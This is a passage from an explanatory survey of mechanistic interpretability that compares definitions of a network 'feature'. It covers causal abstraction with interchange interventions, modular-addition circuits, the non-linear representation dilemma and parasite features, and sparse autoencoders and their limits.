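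A defender of the narrower definition could answer that "this model is about to output 'are'" is also a property of the input, because the network computes everything from its input. The property is true of exactly those prompts that lead the model to output "are". But this answer makes the definition almost empty, because it includes any function of the input that the network computes. It also fits poorly with the misrepresentation criterion, because a late state that determines the next word can hardly be wrong about what that word will be.

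It seems better to treat features of the output as more like instructions. Philosophers distinguish representations that are supposed to fit the world, such as maps and beliefs, from those that the world is supposed to fit, such as orders and desires. Yetman limits the account of representation to the first kind, which leaves out "open mouth". An instruction can also fail, when nobody carries it out. But the input has no true label for an instruction, so Harding's correct intervention would have no target.

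Even subject number is hard to classify. The axis that Schiffman found in the late layers might encode either "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb comes next". The two go together on prompts that stop just before the verb, so deleting the axis or steering along it would have the same effect on the verb either way. Prompts such as "The keys on the" could separate them, because the subject is plural but the next word should be a noun or an adjective. If the axis still indicated a plural there, it would encode something about the subject, whereas if it indicated nothing, it would more likely encode the coming verb.

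The broader definition covers all these cases, but it has two problems. First, it admits data that no later computation uses, since data can be useful without being used, as Baker and colleagues' distinction makes clear. Requiring that a later computation use the data easily fixes this. The second problem, the loss of labels, is harder to fix. Harding's tests depend on labels such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, which anyone who knows English can check. For "food and hunger", there may be no such label that can be determined from the input. A researcher would first have to describe the computation in which this feature is a step in order to say what the feature is and when the network has got it wrong.

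## Features as variables in the algorithm that the network runs

Olah suggested that a trained network resembles a compiled program. If so, its features are the program's variables, the intermediate values that the program computes from the input and uses to compute the output. On this view, researchers have to describe the computation before they can identify the features. The view fits cases like "food and hunger", since a variable needs only a rule that sets its value and a role in later steps.

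*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a node in a causal graph, which gives it both an input side and an output side. The carry in schoolbook addition is an example. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens column. The carry's input side is the rule that it equals 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9, and its output side is that it raises the tens digit by one. If a network computed whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 but never used the result to set the tens digit, it would not have the carry as a feature under this definition.

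A network that adds correctly doesn't necessarily use a carry, since it could have memorised a table of sums. Researchers therefore need a criterion for which algorithm a network runs when several would give the same answers. The leading proposal is causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if the two give the same answers and respond in the same way to interventions on their internal states.

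### Testing an algorithm step by step

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the correct answer is "true" if *a* matches *b* and *c* matches *d*, or if neither pair matches. In symbols, the network has to compute (*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*).

The test begins with a proposed algorithm. The obvious one computes *V*₁ = (*a* = *b*) and *V*₂ = (*c* = *d*), then checks whether *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the same. A program could also compute only *V*₁ and get the answer from *V*₁, *c* and *d* in a single step, or it could keep a copy of *a* and make all the comparisons at the end. All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, so nobody can tell them apart by their outputs.

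Next, the researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a handcrafted network simple enough that one can find the map by eye. The four neurons in its first hidden layer compute ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), ReLU(*c* − *d*) and ReLU(*d* − *c*). The first two are equal (both zero) only when *a* = *b*, so the map sets *V*₁ to "true" if they are equal and "false" otherwise. It sets *V*₂ from the other two in the same way. With *p* = |*a* − *b*| and *q* = |*c* − *d*|, the later layers compute the score |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*), and the network answers "false" if the score is positive and "true" if it isn't.

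The researcher then performs the same interchange intervention, or patching, on the algorithm and on the network. Both run on one input, the base, but *V*₁ and the network's first two neurons take their values from another, the source. Here is one such intervention, worked through with numbers:

| Run | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | Algorithm's answer | First-layer neurons | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
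| Base (3, 3, 5, 8) | true | false | false | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.03 | false |
| Source (1, 4, 7, 7) | false | true | false | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.03 | false |
| Base with *V*₁ from the source | false | false | true | 0, 3, 0, 3 | −5.94 | true |

The answer to both inputs is "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" for the mixture, and the network also outputs "true". The network could not have matched this prediction by repeating its answer to either input.

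A map that wrongly assigned *V*₁ to the first and third neurons would fail. The same swap would leave the layer at 0, 0, 0, 3, so the network would still output "false" where the algorithm predicts "true".

The last step is to repeat this for many pairs of inputs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions on which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If each object is one of three shapes, there are 81 inputs and so 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for each variable. An accuracy of 1 means that the algorithm predicted every outcome. When the answer is true or false and both are equally common, guessing gives 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is little evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

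### Learning the map

In a trained network, variables rarely have dedicated neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2024) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn the map between variables and the network's representations. Earlier methods had to test sets of neurons one after another.

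The method first applies an invertible function φ to the activation to express it in new coordinates. In the original version, φ is a rotation, so each new coordinate is the position along some direction in activation space. The researcher reserves a few of the coordinates for each variable. For every pair of inputs, the method computes φ(*h*) for both, copies the reserved coordinates from the source to the base, applies φ⁻¹ to get back an ordinary activation, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts φ to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Finally, the researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

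The coordinates that no variable needs form a leftover subspace. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this subspace is meant to hold activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. Researchers originally chose how many coordinates to reserve for each variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, introduced a version of the method that also learns this number.

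According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, no assignment of whole neurons made the obvious algorithm fit a network trained on hierarchical equality, but the search found a rotation of one hidden layer that revealed *V*₁ and *V*₂.

However, a perfect alignment does not guarantee that the network represents the variable as a unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also found perfect alignments for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". But the aligned part of the activation decomposed into separate representations of the two words' identities, so the network may have stored both identities and computed the relation later. The representation of equality did not decompose this way, which makes it a better candidate for a real variable.

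### How a variable gets its content

A variable in a diagram is only a letter, so something has to make *V*₂ mean "*c* and *d* match". Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and argue that the variables in between can get content from their causal role. On this view, *V*₂ means that *c* and *d* match because a match sets it to "true" and later steps use its value as the result of that comparison.

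They test this proposal against Harding's three criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation. In a normal run, the value of *V*₂ correlates perfectly with whether *c* and *d* match, so it carries that information. The algorithm uses this information, since it needs the right value of *V*₂ to get the right answer. *V*₂ can also misrepresent *c* and *d*. If someone sets it to "false" when they match, the final answer will be wrong too.

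A network that implements the algorithm inherits these contents. In the handcrafted network, the third and fourth neurons together represent whether *c* and *d* match. After a rotation, the vehicle is a direction or a region of activation space. With more complicated maps, even that may be too simple, and Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we then have to think of the vehicle in terms of the operations that put the network into the relevant state.

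Misrepresentation is harder to establish for a trained network than for the algorithm. Suppose that a network follows the algorithm except that it treats 5 and 8 as a match. A second algorithm, whose *V*₂ means "*c* and *d* match, or they are 5 and 8", fits this network perfectly, and by its standard the network has made no mistake. This is the same problem as with the frog and the cardboard worm. As Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge, we can say that the network misrepresents 5 and 8 as equal only if we prefer the original algorithm, which fits slightly less well. They mention two possible grounds for that preference. A larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, or the simpler algorithm may predict more. Neither follows from causal abstraction, so the theory needs a further assumption to meet Harding's third criterion.

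Treating features as variables in an algorithm improves on probes in one respect, because the algorithm predicts a definite answer for every intervention, whereas Harding had to ask whether the output got worse "in an expected way". But interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the network's answers, so it doesn't reveal whether an intervention also disturbed properties that the algorithm leaves out.

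### What the middle layer of a tiny network computes

All this assumes that someone can think of the right algorithm. Modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, shows how hard that is. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the learned algorithm, which turns addition into rotation around a circle.

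The algorithm, whose steps *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets out, represents each number *a* as an angle ω*a*, by means of cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*). It does this for a handful of frequencies ω. It then finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as:

cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*)

Finally, the network computes cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every possible answer *c*, which is largest when *c* is correct. Adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its cosine, so the network can handle wrapping around without a separate step. Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights and activations and by ablating individual frequencies.

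The identity contains products, but ReLU neurons do not multiply their inputs together, so it is not obvious how the MLP could compute them. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every possible input and found that multiplication described the MLP's output well, but they could not tell from this how the MLP computed the products.

One of them later guessed that it used squares. Since *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, a network can multiply if it can square, and a few ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with straight segments. This method would work, but training may have produced a different one.

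A third account came almost two years after the first. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that add modulo 59 and whose attention simply averages the two numbers' representations. Averaging gives the angle halfway between *ka* and *kb*, which is *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, where *k* is the frequency. It also shrinks the result by a factor of cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2). The MLP then has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own phase φ, a fixed shift of the angle, and that its effect on the score for answer *c* varies with double that phase. Leaving aside the shrinking, which is the same for every neuron, the contributions add up to an approximation of an integral:

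∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over phases from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the method taught in school for estimating an area.

This account has much better evidence than the guess about squares. For the four frequencies of the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differs from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. They also derived limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the model on every input. These limits are loose, at 48 to 70 per cent, but an account unrelated to the weights would probably not have yielded a limit below 100 per cent. Of the 151 models they trained, 100 had neurons that each wrote the same main frequency they read, as the account requires. In those 100, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of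 the frequencies.

Averaging and doubling alone do not fully explain the scores. If they did, the scores would shrink along with cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2). A formula with this factor explained 86 per cent of the variance in the scores, but the formula without it, which belongs to the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, explained 98 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weak second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which adds to the scores exactly when the factor is close to zero.

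In all three accounts, the layer's output encodes the cosine and sine of the combined angle, but the steps that produce this output differ. The accounts don't strictly conflict, because Yip and colleagues studied a different architecture from the original one. The cosines are thus well-supported variables at one level of description, even though researchers who had identified them did not know what the 512 neurons in between were doing.

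The level of description also affects whether two networks count as running the same algorithm. Researchers had taken the version with averaging and the original version for different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are instances of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. In their account, each neuron responds only to an "approximate coset", roughly a set of numbers at nearly regular intervals. If they are right, two networks can share all their variables in the abstract description but differ in a more detailed one.

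### Any algorithm can fit any network

The main objection to causal abstraction is that the test is too easy to pass unless the alignment map is restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
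- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, that every input produces a distinct activation. A sufficiently complicated map can then handle the activations one by one, like a lookup table. The third assumption guarantees that, whatever answer the algorithm predicts after a swap, some activation makes the network give that answer, so the map can send the result of the swap there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the proof as relying on an extreme form of overfitting.

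The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, under simple theories of what it takes to run a program, claims that a system runs a particular program are trivially true. Others replied that the system must also share the program's causal structure. Causal abstraction already includes that requirement, so Geiger, Harding and Icard see the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument.

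A map that exists in theory might still be impossible to find, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They first trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes *V*₁ and *V*₂ fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so where the network appeared to store these variables depended on the choice of map. When they applied the most powerful maps to the first layer of untrained networks with random weights, the accuracy still exceeded 80 per cent.

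They then studied indirect object identification in language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. In randomly initialised Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. These models cannot do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, and the map must have supplied most of whatever ability the test detected.

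The complexity of the map was still informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. As training proceeds, the network seems to do more of the computation that the map had to do at first. Algorithms could therefore be compared by how complex a map each one needs, but nobody has a principled way to weigh a simpler map against a better fit. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never resolved it.

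Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, even a perfect fit is uninformative.

Several algorithms can fit the same network even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. For a network that computes exclusive-or (true if exactly one of two inputs is true), both of the algorithms they tried fitted perfectly. They counted 159 perfect minimal mappings between algorithm and network, and 85 parts of the network that could each reproduce its behaviour alone. The counts grew with the size of the network.

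Some of this variety is harmless. The algorithm for hierarchical equality that computes only *V*₁ is a less detailed version of the one that computes both variables, so a network can implement both. But an algorithm can compute exclusive-or either as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Only the first version has a variable for "both inputs are true". If both versions fit a network equally well, causal abstraction does not settle whether "both inputs are true" is one of its features.

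### Whether linear maps solve the problem

One reply is to allow only linear maps, since these could not fit every algorithm to every network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map in advance instead of learning it. The map keeps some of the network's activations unchanged and ignores the rest. This prevents the map from overfitting, but it loses the main advantage of distributed alignment search, its ability to find variables spread over many neurons.

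The restriction to linear maps needs a justification, because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for one in the architecture of transformers. The final step from the last activation to the scores for the next token is linear, and so is the step by which an attention head copies information from one position to another. Suppose such a step reads a property from the activation *h* by computing *w*·*h*, where *w* is a fixed list of weights. Only the component of *h* along *w* can affect the result, so two contexts with the same value of the property must have the same component along *w*, however much their activations differ otherwise. The property therefore corresponds to the same direction in activation space in every context.

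Saurez, Lee and Har also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. In some runs, the model got about 95 per cent of the answers right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent right, and the numbers did not lie on a circle. In other runs, the numbers did lie on a circle, and the probe also succeeded.

The argument explains why linear methods often work, but it doesn't show that all of a network's variables are linear. Its theorem covers only properties that a linear step can decode, so it assumes much of what a defender of linear maps needs to show. The experiment even suggests that some variables may not be linear, because the MLPs in an ordinary transformer also read activations nonlinearly, and a variable that only they read could have the kind of encoding that the probe missed. Geiger, Harding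 and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in nonlinear form, though other researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. This gives some support to linear maps in practice, but most researchers have searched with linear methods, which would overlook such variables.

A more serious problem is that linear maps can also find variables that aren't part of the network's algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine an English model that chooses "is" or "are" by the subject's number, with an added neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. A linear map can still make it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

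Suppose *g* is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and *n* is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" then has *g* = −1 and *n* = −1, and "the woman" has *g* = +1 and *n* = −1. An invertible linear map can turn these into the coordinates *g* and *n* − *g*, which are −1 and 0 for "the man". An interchange intervention that replaces the first coordinate with its value from "the woman" gives +1 and 0. In the original coordinates, this is *g* = +1 and *n* = +1, so the model now treats the subject as plural and prefers "are". The gender swap affects the verb because changing *g* while keeping *n* − *g* fixed also changes *n*.

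Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated in the network's own computation. They also prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions. An earlier illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, in which the second direction is normally dormant, is a special case. In Pythia-1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changes whether the verb is singular or plural. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated the activation and then applied a further linear map to just two coordinates.

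Nobody would have seriously proposed that algorithm, but the same method also found a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, and adding with a carry is a quite plausible algorithm. The experimenters gave the model 27 + 64 and replaced the value of the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry. This should have changed the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well in several layers. Rotations alone had failed to find the carry, so one might have concluded that the model stores it in a slightly more complicated way.

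The geometry suggested otherwise, because in the two-dimensional space the map found, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. For the real dependence of verbs on subject number, the two corresponding directions lined up. Deleting the two-dimensional space lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the space to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

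The linear reply answers only part of the objection. Under it, the theorem that any algorithm fits any network no longer applies, and a map has little capacity to learn the task by itself. But the reply relies on an assumption about how networks encode variables, which a good fit cannot confirm, and it still allows parasite features.

In a different reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict the network's behaviour in new situations. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by computing *V*₁ and *V*₂, the same algorithm should also work for arrows pointing up and down. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how well models would do on variants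 of a task, such as ones with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

This standard exposes some bad maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps for indirect object identification on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. The gender algorithm fails even sooner, because it predicts that the model will write "the woman are". The carry is harder to rule out this way, because an algorithm with a carry correctly predicts the answer to every addition problem that the model gets right. Only the geometry and the deletion suggested that the model was not using the variable the map had found.

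## Features as directions in a learned dictionary

In much practical work, a feature is one of the directions that dictionary learning finds in a network's activations. An algorithm searches for a set of directions from which a few can be combined to approximate each activation, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. With other methods, researchers have to choose a property before they can test for it. For example, they can't test whether a network carries the one when adding unless they have already thought of that possibility, and they can't train a probe without labels for the property they chose.

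### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual search method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength for every latent:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, where *b* is a constant:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each latent has its own row of *W*ₑ, which determines when it is active, and its own direction *d*, which it adds to the reconstruction. The ReLU keeps every strength at zero or above. There are usually more latents than dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

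Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average, over billions of activations, of this loss:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ. Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but a count changes only in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no information about how to adjust the weights. The penalty therefore sums the latents' strengths instead. As Barez and colleagues explain, training usually holds each *d* at length one. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every *d*, without making any latent inactive.

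The L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) underestimate the strength of directions and miss weak ones entirely. Suppose an activation has strength *a* along some direction, and one latent has exactly that direction. If the latent's value is *z* and the penalty's weight is λ, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and top-*k* SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that only the *k* strongest latents stay active. All of them still aim to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents.

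### From active texts to a label

Training does not label the directions it produces. To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. They, or often a language model, then look for what the passages have in common. The resulting label is a hypothesis, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should predict the latent's activity on new texts, including texts that nearly fit the label. For a latent labelled "plural subject", texts that nearly fit would include sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun next to it.

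One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the latent's strength is above 5, the token is in Arabic script 98 per cent of the time, but when the latent is barely active, the figure is 25 per cent. Anyone who read only the top examples would think the latent is more specific than it is. The latent also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent was active.

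Labels based on the texts that activate a latent describe what the latent correlates with. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a label that predicts new activations well does not confirm what the latent does in the network. Researchers can also label a latent by its effects, such as the words it makes more likely. The two labels may disagree, as they did for the "plural subject" latent in Pythia-70M.

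### How "feature" came to mean "latent"

Sparse dictionaries are older than language models. Neuroscientists had proposed that the brain represents an input with a few active units out of a large set. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field found that sparse decompositions of natural images resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex.

Superposition connected this idea to features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network with superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, an SAE's hidden layer could be a reconstruction of a layer in that larger network, since it has more units than the original layer and few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues had already defined features by the neurons of a sufficiently large network, so calling the SAE's units features extended that definition only slightly.

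An alternative was to train language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing most neurons to be inactive, but the remaining neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

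*Towards Monosemanticity* uses the word "feature" for two things. In the theoretical part, Bricken and colleagues suppose that there is a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones are built, and write, "We call these directions features." In the experiments, features are the numbered units of particular SAEs, such as A/1/3450, which responds to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or only conveniently described by them. Using one word for both things would be harmless if SAEs found exactly the basic set, but whether they do is one of the main questions about SAEs.

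Some later authors therefore separate the two again. When the post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) states the hypothesis in its title, it uses "feature" only for a direction with a specific function in the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes, and call an SAE's units latents. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain in a footnote that many people prefer "latent" because "feature" refers to several ideas. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses both words because it compares the latents of SAEs with the true features of synthetic data.

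The older usage was still common in 2026. Barez and colleagues use the established term "dead features" for dictionary elements that never or almost never activate, which can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a poorly tuned SAE. Their own definition requires a feature to both predict and affect something, so an element that never activates isn't a feature.

### The case for learned dictionaries

The best argument for dictionaries assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a large fixed set. The pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows why this would help. Five features share two dimensions, so in general infinitely many combinations of feature strengths fit the same activation. But if only one feature is ever present at a time, every activation lies on one of five rays from the origin. Someone who plotted the activations would see the five directions without knowing anything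 about the features.

The sparsity penalty lets an SAE find them too. The directions have length one, so the strengths in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation (ignoring the constant *b*). The sum equals that length only if all the active latents point exactly along the activation. Among dictionaries that reconstruct everything, the one with the lowest penalty therefore has one latent along each ray. Classical results on dictionary learning extend this to sums of several directions. Barez and colleagues say these results guarantee that the true directions can be recovered, up to their order and scale, if they are close enough to perpendicular to each other. The same researchers doubt that language models meet this condition, since the models' features are probably too strongly related.

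If the assumption holds, nobody has to guess the features in advance. Bricken and colleagues didn't set out to find a latent for Arabic script, and they would not have found one by looking at neurons, because the neuron that correlated best with this latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Sharkey and colleagues mention another case, in which Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They found a single latent whose activity classified the sentences more accurately than the official labels, which included mistakes that a probe would have been trained on.

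A dictionary is trained only on activations, so a latent's effect on the model's output is independent evidence about that latent. When Bricken and colleagues deleted the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held the latent at its highest observed strength after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model continued in Arabic script. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a latent in it whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the original Arabic latent.

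They chose these examples partly because they are easy to check, and in a one-layer model each latent has a nearly linear effect on the output. The results prove that such latents exist, but not that they are typical. In larger models, errors in the reconstruction complicate the test. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. If a researcher switches off one latent and passes on the rest of the reconstruction, the output reflects both the missing latent and this error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids the problem by changing only the latent in question:

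*h*′ = *h* + (*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

Everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. The edited activation may still be unlike any that the network normally produces.

Evidence for the starting assumption is weaker than these successes may suggest. For the trained networks in their survey, Shi and colleagues found no report that specified a list of features and a way of reading them, then measured whether a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

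### What the loss leaves out

The SAE's loss compares *h* with *ĥ* and adds up the strengths, but does not depend on the layers after *h*. Replacing all those layers with random weights would not change the dictionary that an SAE trained on *h* learns. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents could therefore reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to what the network does. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, calls such structure "features of the activations", as opposed to "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations.

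A dictionary can include a property that the network doesn't use, such as the subject's gender in the idle neuron example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues. It can also omit a property that the network does use. Suppose a property has a strength of only 0.1, but the next layer multiplies it by 100. In the simple case above, its latent disappears once λ reaches 0.2, and leaving it out adds only 0.01 to the reconstruction error. This is realistic, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a property their network computed perfectly accounted for only a small share of the variance.

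An SAE may divide the properties in the activations wrongly even when all of them are important to the network. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle) by six directions of length one, all at right angles. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, so its length is √2. One possible dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. Another has a latent for each of the nine combinations, pointing halfway between its colour and its shape.

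| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 6 | 9 |
| Active on a blue square | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | "blue square" at √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Summed strength | 2 | about 1.41 |

The combined latents have the lower loss for every positive λ. A top-*k* SAE that allows only one active latent would also have to use them. The encoder can compute them. For example, if *c* is the "blue" direction and *s* is the "square" direction, the latent for blue squares can be ReLU(√2(*c*·*h* + *s*·*h*) − √2), which is √2 for a blue square and zero for the other eight combinations.

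Now suppose that one part of the next layer reads only the colour and another reads only the shape. Nothing in the network responds specifically to blue squares, yet the dictionary has a latent for them and none for blue or for square. The sparsity penalty recovers the pentagon because it favours a single latent that points exactly along each activation. It does the same here, but the activation's direction is a mixture of blue and square.

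Interventions on the latents may not reveal the mistake. To turn a blue square into a blue circle, a researcher would switch off "blue square" and switch on "blue circle" in the combined dictionary, or switch off "square" and switch on "circle" in the separate one. Both edits produce the same activation and therefore the same network output. Testing a new combination would be more informative. If the training data had contained no blue squares, the eight remaining combined latents would all be inactive when one appeared, and the SAE would reconstruct nothing. The six separate latents would still reconstruct the blue square's activation perfectly.

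SAEs make this kind of mistake in practice. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) used a smaller version of the problem, in which every example had one property from each of two pairs. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs with the lowest loss almost always learned combinations of properties. When three quarters of the examples contained just one property instead, the SAEs found the separate properties more often, but still not reliably. Anders and colleagues expect combinations to be less of a problem when there are many possible values, because each combination is then rarer.

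Dictionaries learned from real models may also have merged features. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) suggests that the network represents "the", "mathematics" and "physics" separately, and that the SAE merged them because they often occur together. Till proposed an additional penalty on latents whose directions are not at right angles to each other. The penalty did not help in Anders and colleagues' toy network, where the combined directions were also at right angles.

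One commenter on the post by Anders and colleagues disputed that the SAEs had failed. The commenter argued that the experimenters chose which directions to call the true ones, and that a different choice could have produced the same activations, so an SAE trained only on activations can't be expected to recover the one they made. That seems right, but it supports the objection to defining features as latents. If the activations don't determine which directions are the features, a method that uses only activations can't identify them.

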